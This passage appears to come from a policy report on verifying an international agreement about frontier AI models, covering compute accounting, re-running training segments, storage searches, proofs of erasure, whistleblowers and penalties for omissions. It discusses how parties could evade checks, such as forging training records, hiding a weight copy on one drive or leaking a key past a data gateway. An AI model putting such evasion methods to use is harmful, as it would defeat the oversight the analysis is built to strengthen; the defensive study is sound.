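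A verifier could also estimate operations from electricity use, by metering the power the chips draw and converting it with a model of the hardware. But chips often repeat calculations during training because that is quicker than storing the results. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a company truthfully declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the example cluster's total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP came from power readings, the entire remainder of 6 × 10²⁴ could be repeated work, equal to about a quarter of the declared total. It could also have gone into training a secret model, and the verifier couldn't tell which from the meters alone. Wasil and colleagues think coarse energy readings may reveal only large violations.

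The third way is to compare patterns in a cluster's power use and network traffic. Training a particular model makes both rise and fall in a characteristic way, so a verifier who had measured that pattern once, with access to the code, could check that later readings match it. Researchers don't yet know whether someone could imitate the pattern while doing other work.

Limiting the connections between chips would make some of this measurement unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group can answer text requests but can't exchange data quickly enough to join a large training run, so the verifier doesn't need a full account of its work. This only partly solves the problem for an inventory, because in 90 days at 40% utilisation, 128 of the example chips could still perform 4 × 10²³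 FLOP, enough for four substantial fine-tuning runs.

Researchers are also trying to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, addresses how to prove that a known cluster ran nothing undeclared. This could strengthen one of the four checks, but the paper does not cover hidden clusters, which are probably the weak point.

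### Tying a run to its weights

These checks work only if the declared runs took place. A company could hide a secret model by declaring a fictitious run of the same size and listing some weights as its output. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the declared data and code produced the listed weights. Repeating the whole run would show whether they did, but it would take as much computing as the original, so researchers have proposed repeating short, randomly chosen parts of it.

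The idea came from outside arms control. Jia and colleagues introduced it in 2021 under the name "proof-of-learning", and Shavit applied it to the monitoring of large training runs in 2023. In the same year, Choi and colleagues added tests to catch records of training that never happened. *SciCheck* (2026), which is meant for checking scientific work, gives a clear recent version:

1. The developer divides the run into segments with a fixed number of training steps.
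2. For each segment, it commits to the checkpoint at the start, the list of data used and the weights at the end.
3. A random number that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, decides which segments the verifier will check.
4. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint and repeats the steps on the same data.
5. It measures how far its result is from the weights the developer committed to, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

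If the weights moved 10 units and the repeat ended 0.01 units from the committed result, rounding differences between chips would probably explain the gap. If the repeat ended 8 units away, the developer's record would be wrong.

Each segment has to begin where the one before it ended, so an unbroken chain leads from the random starting weights to the finished model. If the hash of the final weights matches the hash in the inventory, the run produced the model listed there. By counting operations while it repeats a segment, the verifier also learns how much computing the full run needed, which it must know to account for the cluster's use.

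How long the check takes depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. The one-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example took 500,000 steps and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a checkpoint every 1,250 steps. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 52 hours to repeat one segment, the training between two consecutive checkpoints. If 5% of the segments were false, the verifier would have to check about 45 for a 90% chance of finding one, which would take more than three months. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, the same number of checks would take four days, but the developer would produce 10,000 checkpoints of 14 TB each.

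*SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by choosing segments to check during training, after which the developer can delete the rest. It does this once per epoch, or full pass through the training data. Large language models are trained on much of their data only once, so the parties would have to choose more often. If they chose daily, the developer in the example would hold about 1,400 TB of unchecked checkpoints at a time, which a company that can train such a model can afford.

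*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes another way to reduce the burden. After every training step, a program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much thinner table and hashes the result. These short fingerprints form a chain, and the verifier occasionally asks for a step to be repeated. Tampering with a few weights would change the fingerprint. To keep it intact, someone would have to alter a great many weights, which a repeat would be more likely to expose. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. If these figures held for larger models, a 100-day run would take up to 19 days longer.

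The method also lets a verifier check whether a particular text was in the training data. That could help with distilled models, since the owner of a teacher model could submit some of its answers to find out whether a student model was trained on them. But the query only matches exact text, so it would miss reworded answers.

The largest frontier models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the largest model in these tests. Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer can't forge or alter the checking program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. That assumption may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which they built the program for. But a government trying to hide a model would have far more resources to attack the program than a research group trying to improve its ranking.

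Mathematical proofs could remove the need for such trust, because a developer can't produce a valid proof for a calculation it didn't perform. But Liu and Sharma consider such methods too slow to be practical, citing a system that takes just under a second to prove each training step of a model with 10 million parameters. *OVIG* (2026) also finds cryptographic proofs too computationally demanding for routine training of large models. It treats repeating the training as more direct evidence than the finished model's behaviour, which can't establish how the developer trained the model.

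Researchers have found ways to forge records that pass the basic re-running check, and have developed further tests in response. For example, a model tends to memorize data it has just been trained on, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data that the record lists for that point in training. Baker and colleagues warn that few experiments have tested these defences and that new attacks remain possible. One of the best defences, putting the training data in a random order, doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. This is a considerable gap because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning in post-training.

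Opinions differ somewhat on how soon a verifier could depend on these methods. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of partial re-running as medium and expected it to need one to five years of development. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. The 2026 papers make the shorter estimates look more plausible for cooperative developers. They change less for hostile governments, because the verifier would still need a cluster that both sides trust.

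### Matching models to runs

A verifier could also start from the models that people can already use and look for the training run that produced each one. Baker and colleagues list a possible check of this kind, which would require a declared training history for any model that a company runs at large scale. Verifiers could extend this requirement to every publicly available model, including those that anyone can download.

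For a downloadable model, the verifier would hash the weights and look for a declared training run whose final weights have the same hash. If a company only sells access to a model, it would have to name the run that produced it, and the verifier could compare answers from the public service with answers from the declared weights. For a modified version of a published model, the verifier would only need to find the run that produced the original.

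The size of the run should also make sense. For the most common kind of language model, a rough rule is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For the 70-billion-parameter models in the distillation example, this rule gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a company released such a model but had declared no run above 10²⁴ FLOP, it might have started from another firm's weights or rented chips in a country outside the agreement. It might also have trained the model with the missing 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the example cluster, since the rule is approximate and the two figures are close.

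A small team could handle even several times the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues estimated for mid-2025. Matching in the other direction would also be useful. If a company declared a large run and no product ever appeared, the verifier could ask where the weights were. The verifier would find shelved models such as GPT-6.1 Astra this way.

The weakness of matching the inventory against public products is that a party hiding a model wouldn't offer it to the public. Baker and colleagues point out that this check would miss models used privately for disinformation or cyberattacks. It would mostly catch companies that were careless or that wanted to profit openly from an unreported model.

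### Models trained before monitoring began

Compute accounting can only start once meters and commitments are in place, so it is of little use for checking the models that a baseline declaration covers. The verifier could try to estimate past computing from the number of chips a company owned. If the example cluster had been running for two years before the agreement, it would have performed about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 10% error in that total is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as all the declared runs in the 90-day example combined, and the real error would probably be larger because nobody was measuring.

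Old job logs would narrow the estimate, but the company kept them without supervision and could have edited them. Chips also don't keep a physical record of past work the way reactor graphite does, so inspectors could learn little from a chip about how many models it has trained.

Re-running old training is possible in principle if the data, code and checkpoints survive, but developers delete most checkpoints. The developer in the example kept one for every five days of training, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 43 days to repeat the training between two checkpoints. Even a perfect repeat would only confirm that a listed model came from a listed run. It would not reveal a model whose records the company had destroyed.

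Monitoring could still help to date a model found later. Suppose an inspector finds an unlisted model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years into a freeze, and the accounts for every known cluster rule out a training run that large. The model must then be older than the monitoring, or come from a hidden cluster or from outside the agreement. Any of these would be serious, but none would mean that the meters had failed. A party would also have reason to keep an old secret model for a long time, because under a freeze it would not fall behind the models that others are allowed to have.

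### Small runs and copies

Most fine-tuning and distillation uses too little compute for compute accounting to detect. In the earlier example, training the student on its teacher's answers took only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one server with eight of the chips described here could perform in about a week. The 10% error for the 10,000-chip cluster is more than 1,500 times that amount of compute. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave such small-scale work out of their framework, partly because checking it would mean intruding on far more people, including owners of home computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly surveys verification methods only for specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards.

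Models trained below any fixed compute limit also become more capable over time. As training methods become more efficient, 10²⁴ FLOP may in a few years produce a model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10²⁵ today, so an inventory with a fixed threshold would need regular revision. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. They don't expect it to hold back a given ability indefinitely.

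Copying a model's weights uses almost no computing and needn't involve AI chips. Compute accounting can therefore show that somebody made a model, but not how many copies exist.

It does put a limit on what people can do with a secret copy. Serving millions of users takes thousands of chips, and on a known cluster that work would appear as undeclared use. A small operation could continue unnoticed. The most compressed version of the one-trillion-parameter model takes up 0.5 TB, which fits in the memory of eight chips with 80 GB each. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so at 10% utilisation the eight chips would produce

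8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 / (2 × 10¹²) = 400 tokens per second,

or about 35 million a day. This is the output of a few hundred novels, from less than a thousandth of the example cluster. Such a server could write a lot of malicious code.

Special hardware might eventually close part of this gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt a model so that only monitored chips could decrypt it and every use would leave a record. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a system of this type, in which a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip enforces agreed rules. A cheat would have to defeat the protection on a large number of chips to train a forbidden frontier model, but Aarne and Petrie note that defeating it on one chip may be enough to take an existing model out of the system.

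## Searching storage and confirming deletion

Records of computing can't reveal a model that nobody is running. An inspector who suspects a hidden copy would have to search for the file itself in data centres that may have 100,000 drives or more. When an owner deletes a model, other governments will want evidence that no copy is left.

### One drive in 100,000

Suppose a company with 100,000 drives has hidden a copy of K-01, the invented base model from the ledger, on one of them. If an inspector picks 1,000 drives at random and reads them completely, the chance of finding the copy is 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%. For a 90% chance, the inspector would have to read 90,000 drives.

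The odds improve if the company uses more drives. With copies on k of N drives, an inspector who reads n drives finds at least one copy with a probability of about

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

| Drives with a copy | Chance of finding one by reading 1,000 drives | Drives to read for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 20,600 |
| 100 | 63% | 2,300 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 460 |

A model that serves customers would be easy to find by searching storage, since it has to be on many servers. A company that only wanted to keep a forbidden model for later would put it on one drive, where it would be harder to find.

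Random sampling works better for checking what chips have computed, and Cankaya uses it this way in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. With 3,000 checks, a verifier has a 95% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of them are false, however large the data centre is. Someone who wants to gain much from forbidden computing usually has to repeat it, and one discovery is enough to expose them, whereas a file only has to be hidden once. The hidden drive is also a smaller share of a larger site, so if the company doubled its drives to 200,000, the inspector's chance of finding it would fall to 0.5%.

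An inspector with 100 trusted machines would need nearly six months to read 100,000 drives, because a 15 TB drive takes a little over four hours to read at 1 GB per second. The company's own servers could read all the drives in an afternoon, but the inspector would then have to trust their output.

Ordinary software also can't read all the data on a solid-state drive. These drives store data in blocks of flash memory, and a controller keeps a map of the blocks in use. When someone deletes a file, the controller may only remove its blocks from the map, and the data can stay there until the controller erases them. *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory* (2020) therefore requires searching unmapped blocks as well as mapped ones, and warns that temporary memory may also hold a copy. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), reading every physical block is the most reliable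 check, but it takes too much time and money to recommend in practice.

Encryption limits what even a complete search can reveal. An encrypted file looks like random numbers to anyone without the key, and data centres routinely encrypt backups, medical records and customers' files, so half a terabyte of random-looking data is not evidence of a hidden model. If the inspector asks for the key, a cloud provider may truthfully answer that only its customer has it. The parties could agree that the owner of an unexplained file must either decrypt it in a protected room or overwrite it, but a cheat with a second copy elsewhere could overwrite the first and still have the model.

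A search also covers only the buildings that inspectors know about. If there is a 60% chance that any hidden copy is somewhere else, reading every declared drive perfectly would find it at most 40% of the time. Harack and colleagues note that governments can use their own intelligence to learn in broad terms how another state is investing in computing and power, but keeping a copy on a drive in an office safe requires no such investment.

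### How a device can prove that it was wiped

An inspector doesn't have to read a drive to confirm that its old contents are gone. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, described a way for a small device such as a wireless sensor to show this. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The verifier generates as many random bits as the device has writable memory.
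2. The verifier sends the bits, and the device writes them over everything it holds.
3. The device sends the bits back.
4. The verifier compares them with the originals.

Random bits can't be compressed, so a device filled with them has no room for anything else. A device that kept b bits of its old contents would be missing b of the new ones and would have to guess them, with a 2⁻ᵇ chance of getting them all right. If it kept only 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, the chance would be roughly one in 10³⁰.

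Sending all the random data back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik have the device return a keyed hash of it, using the last bits to arrive as the key. The device can't start the calculation until it has received everything, so it has to store all the earlier bits until then. With a plain hash, it could do the calculation as the bits arrived and discard them along the way. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest of three keyed hashes took another 28.

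Checking a random selection of blocks is quicker still. In an example from Perito and Tsudik, a device has kept 1% of its old blocks and the verifier checks 512 blocks. Their formula gives a 99.4% chance of catching the device, although the paper prints 99.94%. A compressed 0.5 TB model would fill 3.3% of a 15 TB drive, so 200 checks would have a 99.9% chance of detecting it. A 6.4 GB adapter would fill only 0.04% of the drive, and the same 200 checks would have an 8% chance of detecting it.

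The proof works only if the verifier knows the device's true capacity. If a company secretly added a flash chip to a drive, the random data could fill the advertised space while the model survived on the extra chip. Perito and Tsudik assume that the hardware is unmodified, and say that no software check could work otherwise. Even unmodified solid-state drives have spare blocks, which replace worn-out ones. If these made up 7% of a 15 TB drive's capacity, they could hold about 1 TB, or two copies of the compressed model. Inspectors would need special access to the controller to overwrite the spare blocks.

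The device must also have no outside help, because it could keep its old contents if it passed the random data to another machine and let that machine answer. Most early methods assume that the device is isolated. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the device's link to any helper is fairly slow. The verifier asks about the contents of the memory and times the replies, so an answer from a distant helper would arrive too late.

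*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven methods on three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. All were feasible, but none was best in every setting. The methods that tolerate a helper guarantee the erasure of only part of the memory. In one example with 8 kilobytes of memory and 71 timed replies, the guarantee covers 90%. If the same share applied to a 15 TB drive, the uncovered 1.5 TB would be slightly too small for K-01 at its full 2 bytes per parameter, but more than enough for a compressed version. Gil-Pons and colleagues want to remove malicious software, so they don't try to protect against the recovery of faint traces of old data with laboratory equipment. Where that matters, inspectors could watch the company shred the drive.

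### Wiping an AI server

Shredding makes less sense for an AI server, which costs far more than a drive. In *Memory Wipes*, a post for the engineering firm Amodo Design, samdorey estimates that one rack of servers has 500 TB of memory and storage. Sending that much random data over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours, so the firm used the approach of Bursuc and colleagues, in which the device fills itself with data it generates from a short random seed.

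Each value in the filler data is a hash that depends on earlier values, so a device that had discarded one would need a long calculation to restore it. The verifier asks for values from random locations and allows a millisecond for each reply. The processor in the firm's test could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, too few to restore a missing value, which would take at least 65,536.

One tray of Nvidia's GB200 servers would take an estimated 43 minutes without disks and about 24 hours with them, with both figures extrapolated from tests on other hardware. The disks are the bottleneck. A test drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged only about 160 MB per second over a full terabyte, and a GB200 tray has 15 TB. Writing to several drives at once might reduce the time.

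A company could defeat the wipe by moving a model between servers just ahead of it, so samdorey wants everything wiped at the same time. Network switches have memory too, and the post leaves open how to wipe it. The wiping software also needs some memory, which the firm hopes to get below about 1 gigabyte, far too little for a frontier model. But 500 servers that each kept that much could together hold the 0.5 TB compressed version in pieces, so inspectors would have to watch the connections between the servers as well as the servers.

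### Three claims about a deleted model

An owner who has wiped a device can show less than the word "deleted" suggests.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This device was wiped | Proof of erasure, or shredding in front of inspectors | What the device held before |
| This declared copy is gone | A hash check of the copy, then an unbroken watch until the wipe | Whether anybody copied it earlier |
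| No copy of this model remains | No direct evidence | What is in all the places nobody has searched |

Without the hash check, a company could offer inspectors an empty drive to wipe. The watch is needed because a wipe shows only what the device held at one moment, and someone could load the model again from another drive a minute later. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as a point during the procedure when the device's writable memory completely matches the verifier's data.

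Watching more wipes does little to show that no copy remains. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that K-01's owner has a secret copy, and then watches the owner wipe all 12 declared ones. The estimate should stay at 20%, because an honest owner and a cheat would both have wiped those 12. If the verifier then carries out a search that would find a secret copy 30% of the time, and finds nothing, the estimate falls to

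0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

Iraq had the same difficulty in 2003, when it could not prove that it had destroyed weapons it no longer had.

An agreement could also require a senior executive to certify in writing that the company has deleted a model. The threat of prosecution for a false certificate might deter a company from cheating its own government, but that threat would be worthless if the government had ordered the deception. Even an honest executive can only certify what the staff found. A certificate would be more useful if it listed the accounts searched, the copies wiped and the people who had access, because inspectors could check each item.

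Some wipes would fail for innocent reasons. If 1% of the 100,000 drives broke down each year, about three would die each day, and none of them could respond to a challenge. Cankaya points out that inspectors can't tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software, and wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate. The simplest rule would be to count each dead drive as full until inspectors had seen it shredded.

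Since nobody can show that the last copy is gone, an agreement shouldn't relax its other controls after a deletion. It could define compliance as the witnessed destruction of every known copy, and make it a violation to possess or run the model afterwards. Monitoring of large chip clusters would have to continue, because it limits how widely anyone could use a surviving copy.

### Keeping the weights in a few places

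Deletion would be easier to confirm if the weights had never left a few declared sites. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to secure a data centre so well that weights can't leave, and then monitor it closely. Inspectors would have far fewer drives to wipe, and they could check records of everything that had gone in or out since the model was trained. An international body could guard one of the sites or hold the only permitted copy.

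RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for a highly secure data center for running models. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. RAND says proven technology is enough to build one today. But the site would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

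*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting a gateway on every link between an ordinary commercial data centre and the outside. The gateway hashes the contents of all traffic and gives the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. The verifier can later pick a hash and have the matching data checked in a protected facility. The gateway also replaces details that could carry a hidden message, such as the exact timing of packets. The design assumes that guards or sensors watch the building.

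Radio signals and power lines could carry data past the gateway. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, the 0.5 TB compressed model would take about 127 years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. If an encrypted backup were already outside, leaking the key would release the model. An agreement that relied on confinement would therefore have to ban outside backups, even encrypted ones.

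## Insiders, intelligence and the handling of omissions

If a manager asks an administrator to copy a model to a private drive, both of them know where the drive is, even if no search of the company's data centres would find it. A verifier might learn about the omission if one of them reports it, accidentally reveals something in an interview, or attracts the attention of a foreign intelligence service.

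None of these methods needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. That expectation is an informal judgement, since no such ban exists to test it on.

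### Who would know about an omission

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres. The first three rows of the table summarise Baker and colleagues on who would know of each violation. The last row covers who would know of a copied file.

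| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| False declaration of a large training run or service | Researchers and engineers on the project; officials and managers who ordered the deception; anyone who tampered with the monitoring |
| Undeclared work on a known cluster | All of these, and the staff who run the cluster |
| Hidden cluster | All of these, and builders, guards, suppliers, and finance, purchasing and legal staff |
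| Secret copy of a finished model | The person who made it, whoever gave the order, and perhaps someone who keeps the drive |

Leaving a whole model out of the declaration is riskier for a company than hiding an extra copy, because everyone who trained the model knows it exists. But they may not know it was left out, especially if the company filed its entries under seal.

Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation. They suggest that developers could be required to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but someone could remove that training.

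### Letting staff check the declaration

Baker and colleagues describe a simple way for employees to check a confidential declaration. The company loads its claims onto a computer in a guarded room, and an employee reads the entries about their own work. Representatives of the company and the verifier supervise without seeing the screen. The verifier takes only a hash from the computer, to confirm that the employee saw the same declaration the company filed. For example, a storage engineer at the invented company in the ledger might notice that the entry for K-01 lists Iowa and Ireland but omits a backup in Nevada.

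The engineer then needs a safe way to tell someone. Encrypted messages may not be enough if the government has cameras in the engineer's office or has tampered with their computer. Baker and colleagues would have the company regularly send all relevant staff to a building that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. If 300 people each went twice a year for half an hour, the visits would take 300 working hours a year.

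A dishonest company could send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the visitors against the names on research papers and social media, and ask questions that only someone in that job could answer. Any member of such a group could also report the deception.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit governments and employers from dismissing, threatening or prosecuting whistleblowers, and would cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped them from reporting a violation. It would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. These protections cover people who report false declarations, so they would also cover people who report a false inventory if the parties added an inventory requirement to the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear safeguards system has no similar protection for informants against their own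 governments.

Paying whistleblowers might persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and, according to Scher, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government may see a similar offer from an international body as a bribe to betray the country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the agreement harder to accept.

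Rewards also encourage false accusations, and even a low rate of these causes trouble in a large company. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each has a 0.1% chance of making a false report. An honest company would then face at least one accusation with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The verifier would learn very little from an accusation without details. Baker and colleagues suggest paying for a report only when other evidence confirms it. Accusations about an inventory are easier to confirm than many others, because a genuine insider can often supply a file path, a job number or the serial number of a drive.

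The company needs protection too, since an employee could use a visit to leak trade secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on the questions in advance. Employees could describe a violation and say where to look, but they couldn't hand over weights, data or code outside a protected system. If the verifier pressed for more, the employees could tell the company.

Interviews can also reveal an omission that nobody meant to disclose. An inspector could ask five administrators separately when the last backup ran, where it went and who had the key. If the company had told them all not to mention one site, they might struggle to give consistent answers to follow-up questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

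Lie detectors would be a poor substitute for such cross-checking. Scher notes that the CIA and the NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would support research into better methods and thinks even a weak signal could prompt further questions. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing lie-detection technology because of its potential for abuse.

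### How much silence tells a verifier

Suppose N people know about a hidden model, and each has a probability p of reporting it during the period in question. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one reports it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In the two cases below, p is 2%. The verifier starts with a 20% suspicion that the company is hiding something, then hears nothing. The new level of suspicion is

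0.2 × (1 − P) / (0.2 × (1 − P) + 0.8).

| | Secret training run | Secret copy |
|---|---|---|
| People who know | 50 | 5 |
| Chance that someone reports it | 64% | 10% |
| Suspicion after silence | 8% | 18% |

Silence is fairly reassuring to a verifier if fifty people would have known about a violation, but hardly informative if only five would have. A secret training run needs engineers to prepare the data, fix crashes and keep the chips busy for months, and others to hide the work from inspectors. Copying the finished weights may take only one person, who never has to touch the drive again.

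The 2% is only an illustration, and the available evidence doesn't settle what it should be. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar formula to estimate leak rates from three secrets that came out. The highest rate, about 0.025% per person per year, was for problems in the FBI's forensic laboratory. Each insider's 2% would be about eight times that rate if it were spread over ten years. At the FBI rate, 50 people would have only about a 12% chance of exposing a secret within ten years.

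Grimes meant his estimates as lower bounds, and he probably counted far more people than knew the secrets. For the US internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, he used the National Security Agency's entire staff of 30,000. If only 300 of them had known, the estimated rate would be 100 times higher. But all three secrets in his sample eventually came out, and including secrets that never did would lower the average.

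The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful because colleagues often share the same fears, loyalties and bosses. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the government watches everyone so closely that nobody dares to speak, and a 10% chance that it doesn't, in which case each person has a 20% chance of reporting. The average is still 2% per person, but the chance that at least one of the 50 reports the model falls from 64% to 10%, and silence lowers the verifier's suspicion only to 18%. Five people deciding independently would give about the same results.

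*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* describes the underlying model as memoryless, meaning that someone who has kept a secret for nine years is as likely to reveal it in the tenth as in the first. Insiders may, however, be more likely to talk after they lose their jobs, move abroad or see their government fall, as Iraqi and Syrian insiders did.

The philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility" helps to explain when silence counts as evidence. As *Suspicious conspiracy theories* summarises it, a conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. Silence under those conditions is some reason to doubt that the conspiracy exists. If members would go to prison for talking, one would expect silence whether or not the conspiracy exists.

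Protecting whistleblowers therefore also helps honest companies, because it makes their employees' silence more convincing. If better protection raised p from 2% to 5%, silence from 50 independent people would reduce the verifier's suspicion from 20% to about 2%, while silence from five would reduce it only to 16%.

### Intelligence services and evidence from use

Intelligence services can recruit an administrator, intercept messages or trace payments for storage without the other government's permission. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, which have decades of experience, rather than give an international body its own spies. The IAEA has often learned of violations from its members' intelligence. Smaller countries might then have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

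*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap, but will also flood intelligence services with disinformation and possibly weaken the security of electronic communications. A source who has seen a drive of undeclared weights could be more useful than thousands of intercepted messages about it.

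Searching for undeclared copies of model weights could create more of them, because a hacker who gets far enough into a network to read a hidden model can usually copy it. A satellite, by contrast, can photograph a missile without acquiring one. The draft by Scher and colleagues borrows a rule from arms control treaties that bars parties from interfering with each other's lawful intelligence gathering. Companies could hardly follow this rule if it stopped them from blocking intruders, so in an AI agreement the rule would probably have to exclude hacking into systems that store weights.

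A hidden copy matters most when someone runs it, and running a large model for many users takes chips that others may notice. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At that ratio, the eight-chip server described earlier would draw about 8 kilowatts, far too little to stand out. Scher warns that checks on how people use models would give high confidence only if they covered nearly all the relevant clusters. Limits on the computing power available for running models could still restrict what an escaped copy can do if nobody finds it.

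### Error, theft or concealment

Suppose an inspector finds K-01 on an unlisted server in Nevada. The hash proves that the file is K-01 but doesn't show how it got there. The company may have forgotten a backup or hidden the model, or someone may have stolen it.

If a company omitted a backup because it forgot about it, the backup's date would fit the company's backup schedule, it would be stored with other old files, and nobody would have run it recently. The company's record of its search might also support this explanation, though the company could have staged all of this evidence.

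If the copy is on somebody else's server, theft is a more likely explanation. The original owner's declaration may have been accurate and complete, as far as it knew, and the party holding the stolen copy may be at fault. But a company that had secretly given a model to its country's defence ministry could also claim theft. The claim is more believable if the company reported the theft before anyone found the copy, and if its logs show an unusual transfer. Since all copies are identical, a rival could also steal K-01 and plant it in Nevada to make the company look dishonest.

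Signs that a copy was deliberately concealed include a misleading file name, edited logs and instructions to staff not to mention a site. Shuffled weights would be especially suspicious, because a company has little reason to rearrange a backup. Evidence that someone had used the copy for secret work would make an innocent explanation even harder to believe.

### When it pays to correct a declaration

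The penalty for an omission affects whether a company will admit a mistake it discovers itself. Suppose the company finds the Nevada backup eight months after filing. To use invented figures, if the full fine is $100 million and the company thinks there is a 10% chance that an inspector will find the backup, the expected cost of saying nothing is $10 million.

| Rule | Cost of admitting the mistake | What the company is likely to do |
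|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: full fine whatever the reason | $100 million | Search hard before filing, then hide anything it missed |
| Six-month grace period, then full fine | Nothing until the deadline, $100 million now | Correct mistakes just before the deadline and hide later finds |
| Penalty-free corrections at any time | Nothing | Admit the mistake, but search less carefully before filing |
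| Graduated inquiry: penalty depends on what an investigation finds | $2 million for the investigation | Admit the mistake if it trusts the investigators |

Under strict liability, the company might also quietly delete the backup. That would remove a copy, but the verifier would never learn that it had existed or whether someone had copied it.

If corrections carry no penalty, a company could deliberately omit a model, wait until an inspector asked about the site where it was stored, and then "correct" the declaration. A country could do the same repeatedly. Syria amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times without making it complete. The exemption from penalties should therefore cover only omissions that a party reports before the verifier asks about them.

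A reduced fine can also encourage admissions if it is lower than the expected cost of silence, which is $10 million in this example. But each party estimates its own chance of discovery, and may put it close to zero for a single drive in a safe. Silence would then look cheaper than paying even a small fine.

None of these rules would do much about deliberate concealment. If a secret copy is worth $50 million to its owner, and declaring it means giving up that value, the owner is still $40 million better off saying nothing, even with an amnesty. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 50% before the owner gained more by disclosing. If a government considers a model vital to its security, no realistic penalty might be high enough to deter it from concealing a copy.

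For the first year, it seems best to let parties correct honest mistakes without penalty if they kept a record of their search. After that, late corrections would lead to an inquiry and a small fine, while concealment would carry the full penalty. This would give companies a reason to keep searching after the baseline declaration, when they are most likely to find forgotten accounts.

### From a question to a temporary pause

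Verifiers will often have only ambiguous evidence, such as an anonymous report or an unexplained backup. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with a formal question. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to provide clarification, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Baker and colleagues also begin with clarification, and cite arms control studies that recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to settle such questions.

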